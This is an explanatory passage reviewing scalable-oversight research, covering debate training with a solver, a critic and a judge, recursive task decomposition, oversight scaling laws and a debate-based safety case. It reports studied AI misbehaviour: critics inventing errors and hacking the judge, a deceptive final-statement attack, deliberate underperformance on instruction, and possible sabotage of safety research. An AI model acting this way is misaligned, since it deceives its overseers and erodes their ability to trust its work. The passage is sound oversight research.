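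When Alice trained against Bob, the judge's verdicts continued to match the truth for much longer than when she trained without him. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak. This is more useful than the higher peak because, on a task with no answer key, a developer couldn't see when accuracy began to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

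Debate also had drawbacks. It took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Bob also learned to exaggerate small ambiguities in a problem's wording. Some of Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because he was rewarded only when Alice lost.

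The two studies used different models, problems and training methods, so no single difference clearly explains why the judge got so much worse in July. One plausible explanation is Bob's length limit, which was 150 words in the August study and 768 tokens, or several hundred words, in the July study. In August's early trials without a limit, Bob won almost every debate. The researchers think that training by debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players. But a short limit may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle error, which is a serious drawback for a method meant for questions that are hard to judge.

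#### Whether Bob has to keep learning

Evidence conflicts on whether Bob must improve along with Alice, as the case for self-play assumes. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, which picks the best of many outputs instead of training the models, found no clear benefit from improving Bob. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. This let the researchers calculate how often Alice would be right if each side chose the best of a given number of its outputs. On programming problems, when the judge saw no criticism, choosing the solutions it liked best made Alice win more often but lowered her accuracy. Adding Bob's criticism prevented this drop in accuracy, even without choosing his best attempts.

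In the August study, by contrast, training with a critic that didn't learn worked no better in early trials than training without one. The researchers concluded that Bob and Alice have to train together.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that choosing the best of several outputs treats each problem separately. In real training, Alice can discover a trick that fools the critic and reuse it on every problem, and an unchanging critic would never learn to expose it. The best-of-*n* study lists this limitation, and its confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit from a better Bob. The study did find the expected effect of judging solutions without an opponent, so the best-of-*n* method may still be useful for rejecting a poor protocol before a full training run.

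In two side experiments from August, the researchers used the correct answers to set the reward for Bob, the critic. He learned to label solutions right or wrong accurately when that was his task, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts were noisy, and the judge may also have been hard to persuade. A debater may therefore be able to work out the truth and still struggle to learn how to convey it, which is a problem for the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

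### Splitting tasks into parts

Ought's early experiments used only people, who each had a short time and saw only part of a problem they were trying to solve together. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a similar idea at OpenAI with a trained model. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had summarised the whole book. A person could judge each summary by reading only the text it summarised. A few of the book summaries were as good as ones written by people.

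The book summary experiment was close to amplification in practice, since people oversaw small steps and nobody had to read the whole text. But because the program divided each book by length, the experiment didn't test whether anyone could work out which subquestions would settle a difficult question.

Newer work trains models to make the split. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), one model learns both to divide problems and to solve the parts:

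1. The model writes several alternative sets of subproblems for one problem.
2. For each set, it writes several attempts at the full solution.
3. Each attempt earns a reward if its final answer matches the known correct answer.
4. Each set of subproblems earns a reward that depends on how well the attempts based on it did, and on whether it has a valid format and number of parts.

Suppose one set of subquestions leads to six correct solutions out of eight and another leads to two. If both sets are otherwise valid, the model learns to prefer sets like the first, without a person having to show it which subquestions to use.

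*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two models instead, much like a separate Questioner and Answerer. The first writes subquestions without answering them. The second receives the whole list with the original question, which shows what each subquestion is for, and uses the list as guidance. In amplification, by contrast, an independent copy answers each subquestion.

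*Recursive Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the tree in HCH, because a model can call further copies of a language model to handle parts of a task. The model writes short programs that search a long text and send pieces of it to those copies. A small model became better at this after training on examples from a much larger one. In another test, the researchers trained a model to find two items in texts of 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The skill carried over to finding eight items in texts of a million tokens. How the model divided the task could greatly affect performance, especially when the text was dense with relevant information.

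These studies support the claim that models can learn to split problems and that splitting can extend what they do. They don't test amplification where it matters most for safety, on questions where people have no answer key and must rely on sound steps. The divide-and-conquer method rewards splits that lead to known correct answers, so a split could earn a high reward by giving the solver a useful hint, even if a person couldn't follow how the parts support the conclusion. Recursive language models use their tree while answering, so they don't test whether distillation can compress a large tree into a single model without losing accuracy.

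Debate with explicit subclaims has fared worse so far, as the failed prover-estimator training by Guan and Hou suggests.

### More rounds and more levels

Both schemes rely on multiple rounds to answer questions that a person can't settle in one step. Most experiments add only one or two rounds, and the results are mixed.

| Study | What the longer version adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Further statements from both sides after Bob's first response | No measurable change |
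| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, normal judge | A reply from Alice | No advantage in early trials |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, weakened judge | A reply from Alice | Better verdicts and more accurate solutions |
| *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* | A reply from Alice | More accurate code and puzzle solutions, less accurate formal proofs |

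In the May study, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the extra statements in 94 to 99% of cases for the three pairs that debate helped. Once a capable judge has seen Bob's objection and can check it directly, more argument adds little. A developer who needs only one label for each solution could therefore ask for one criticism and skip the rest of the debate. The May study didn't train any debaters, so it doesn't show whether longer debates would produce better debaters.

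The August study weakened its judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve a problem alone, so it had to depend on the debaters. Adding Alice's reply brought her accuracy close to what it had been in shorter debates with the normal judge. This result is the most relevant to oversight of much stronger systems, where the judge will also need the debaters' help to follow the problem. The debates themselves were less encouraging, because Bob often invented errors and Alice answered with emphatic language and accusations.

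Longer debates also use more text, which could improve answers even without an opponent. The best-of-*n* study checked this by letting Alice think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs, which a computer can check.

An extra round can also create a new opportunity to deceive. In the July study's longer debates, Bob learned to agree with Alice at first and then attack her solution in his final statement, when she could no longer reply. The researchers suggest that having both sides give their final statements at the same time might prevent this.

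These experiments provide little evidence about deep trees. Finding one wrong number among 1,024 takes ten rounds of halving, and the judge needs every round to reach a question she can settle. In the experiments, the judge could at least attempt the whole problem after one objection. They test whether more discussion helps with a question already in front of the judge, not whether she can be led step by step to an easier one.

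The October study also tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate to another question. After reading a debate about one statement, some people answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the questions they had answered before the debate. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people can transfer what they learn.

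### What a developer would have to show

The judges in the experiments above are usually only somewhat weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in capability grows. They measured the gap in *Elo* points, as in chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as many points as the opponent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the aim of Engels and colleagues as estimating the chance that oversight succeeds at a given gap.

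The four tests were debate, the social deduction game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and a war game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates fell in all four tests as the gap grew.

The study also considers *nested* oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. This keeps each gap small but adds steps that can fail. If each of three steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work 51% of the time. A difference in game ratings is also a rough substitute for the gap between a person and a system that can do research the person can't follow.

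*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from 2025, sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on a model trained through debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch concerns an AI system that does safety research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage that research.

The developer would first need evidence that winning debates requires honesty. This depends on judges giving good verdicts and on a solution to obfuscated arguments. The May study describes its results as a test of a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate labels on problems with known answers.

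The developer would also have to show that training has come close enough to the best strategy. As a practical check, the researchers in the August study made Alice and Bob each play against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob made clear progress only in roughly the first quarter of training and Alice until about 40% of the way through, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. This comparison is more informative than the win rate in self-play, which can stay level while both players keep changing. But two players can settle into a stable pattern that is far from the best strategy.

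Training also depends on the model exploring enough, because it can't reinforce good research that the model deliberately avoids producing. In one August experiment, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but reinforcement learning raised her accuracy to about its usual peak. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. Alice sometimes mentioned the instruction openly, and she still produced enough correct answers for training to reward, whereas a model with hidden goals might avoid producing them.

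Finally, the developer would have to show that the model stays honest once people start using it, and that the setting can tolerate some mistakes. The second condition limits where debate could be used, even if every experiment succeeded. A research assistant that gives bad advice on a few questions in a thousand may do little harm if people can correct the mistakes later, but the same error rate would be unacceptable where a single sabotaged answer could cause a disaster.
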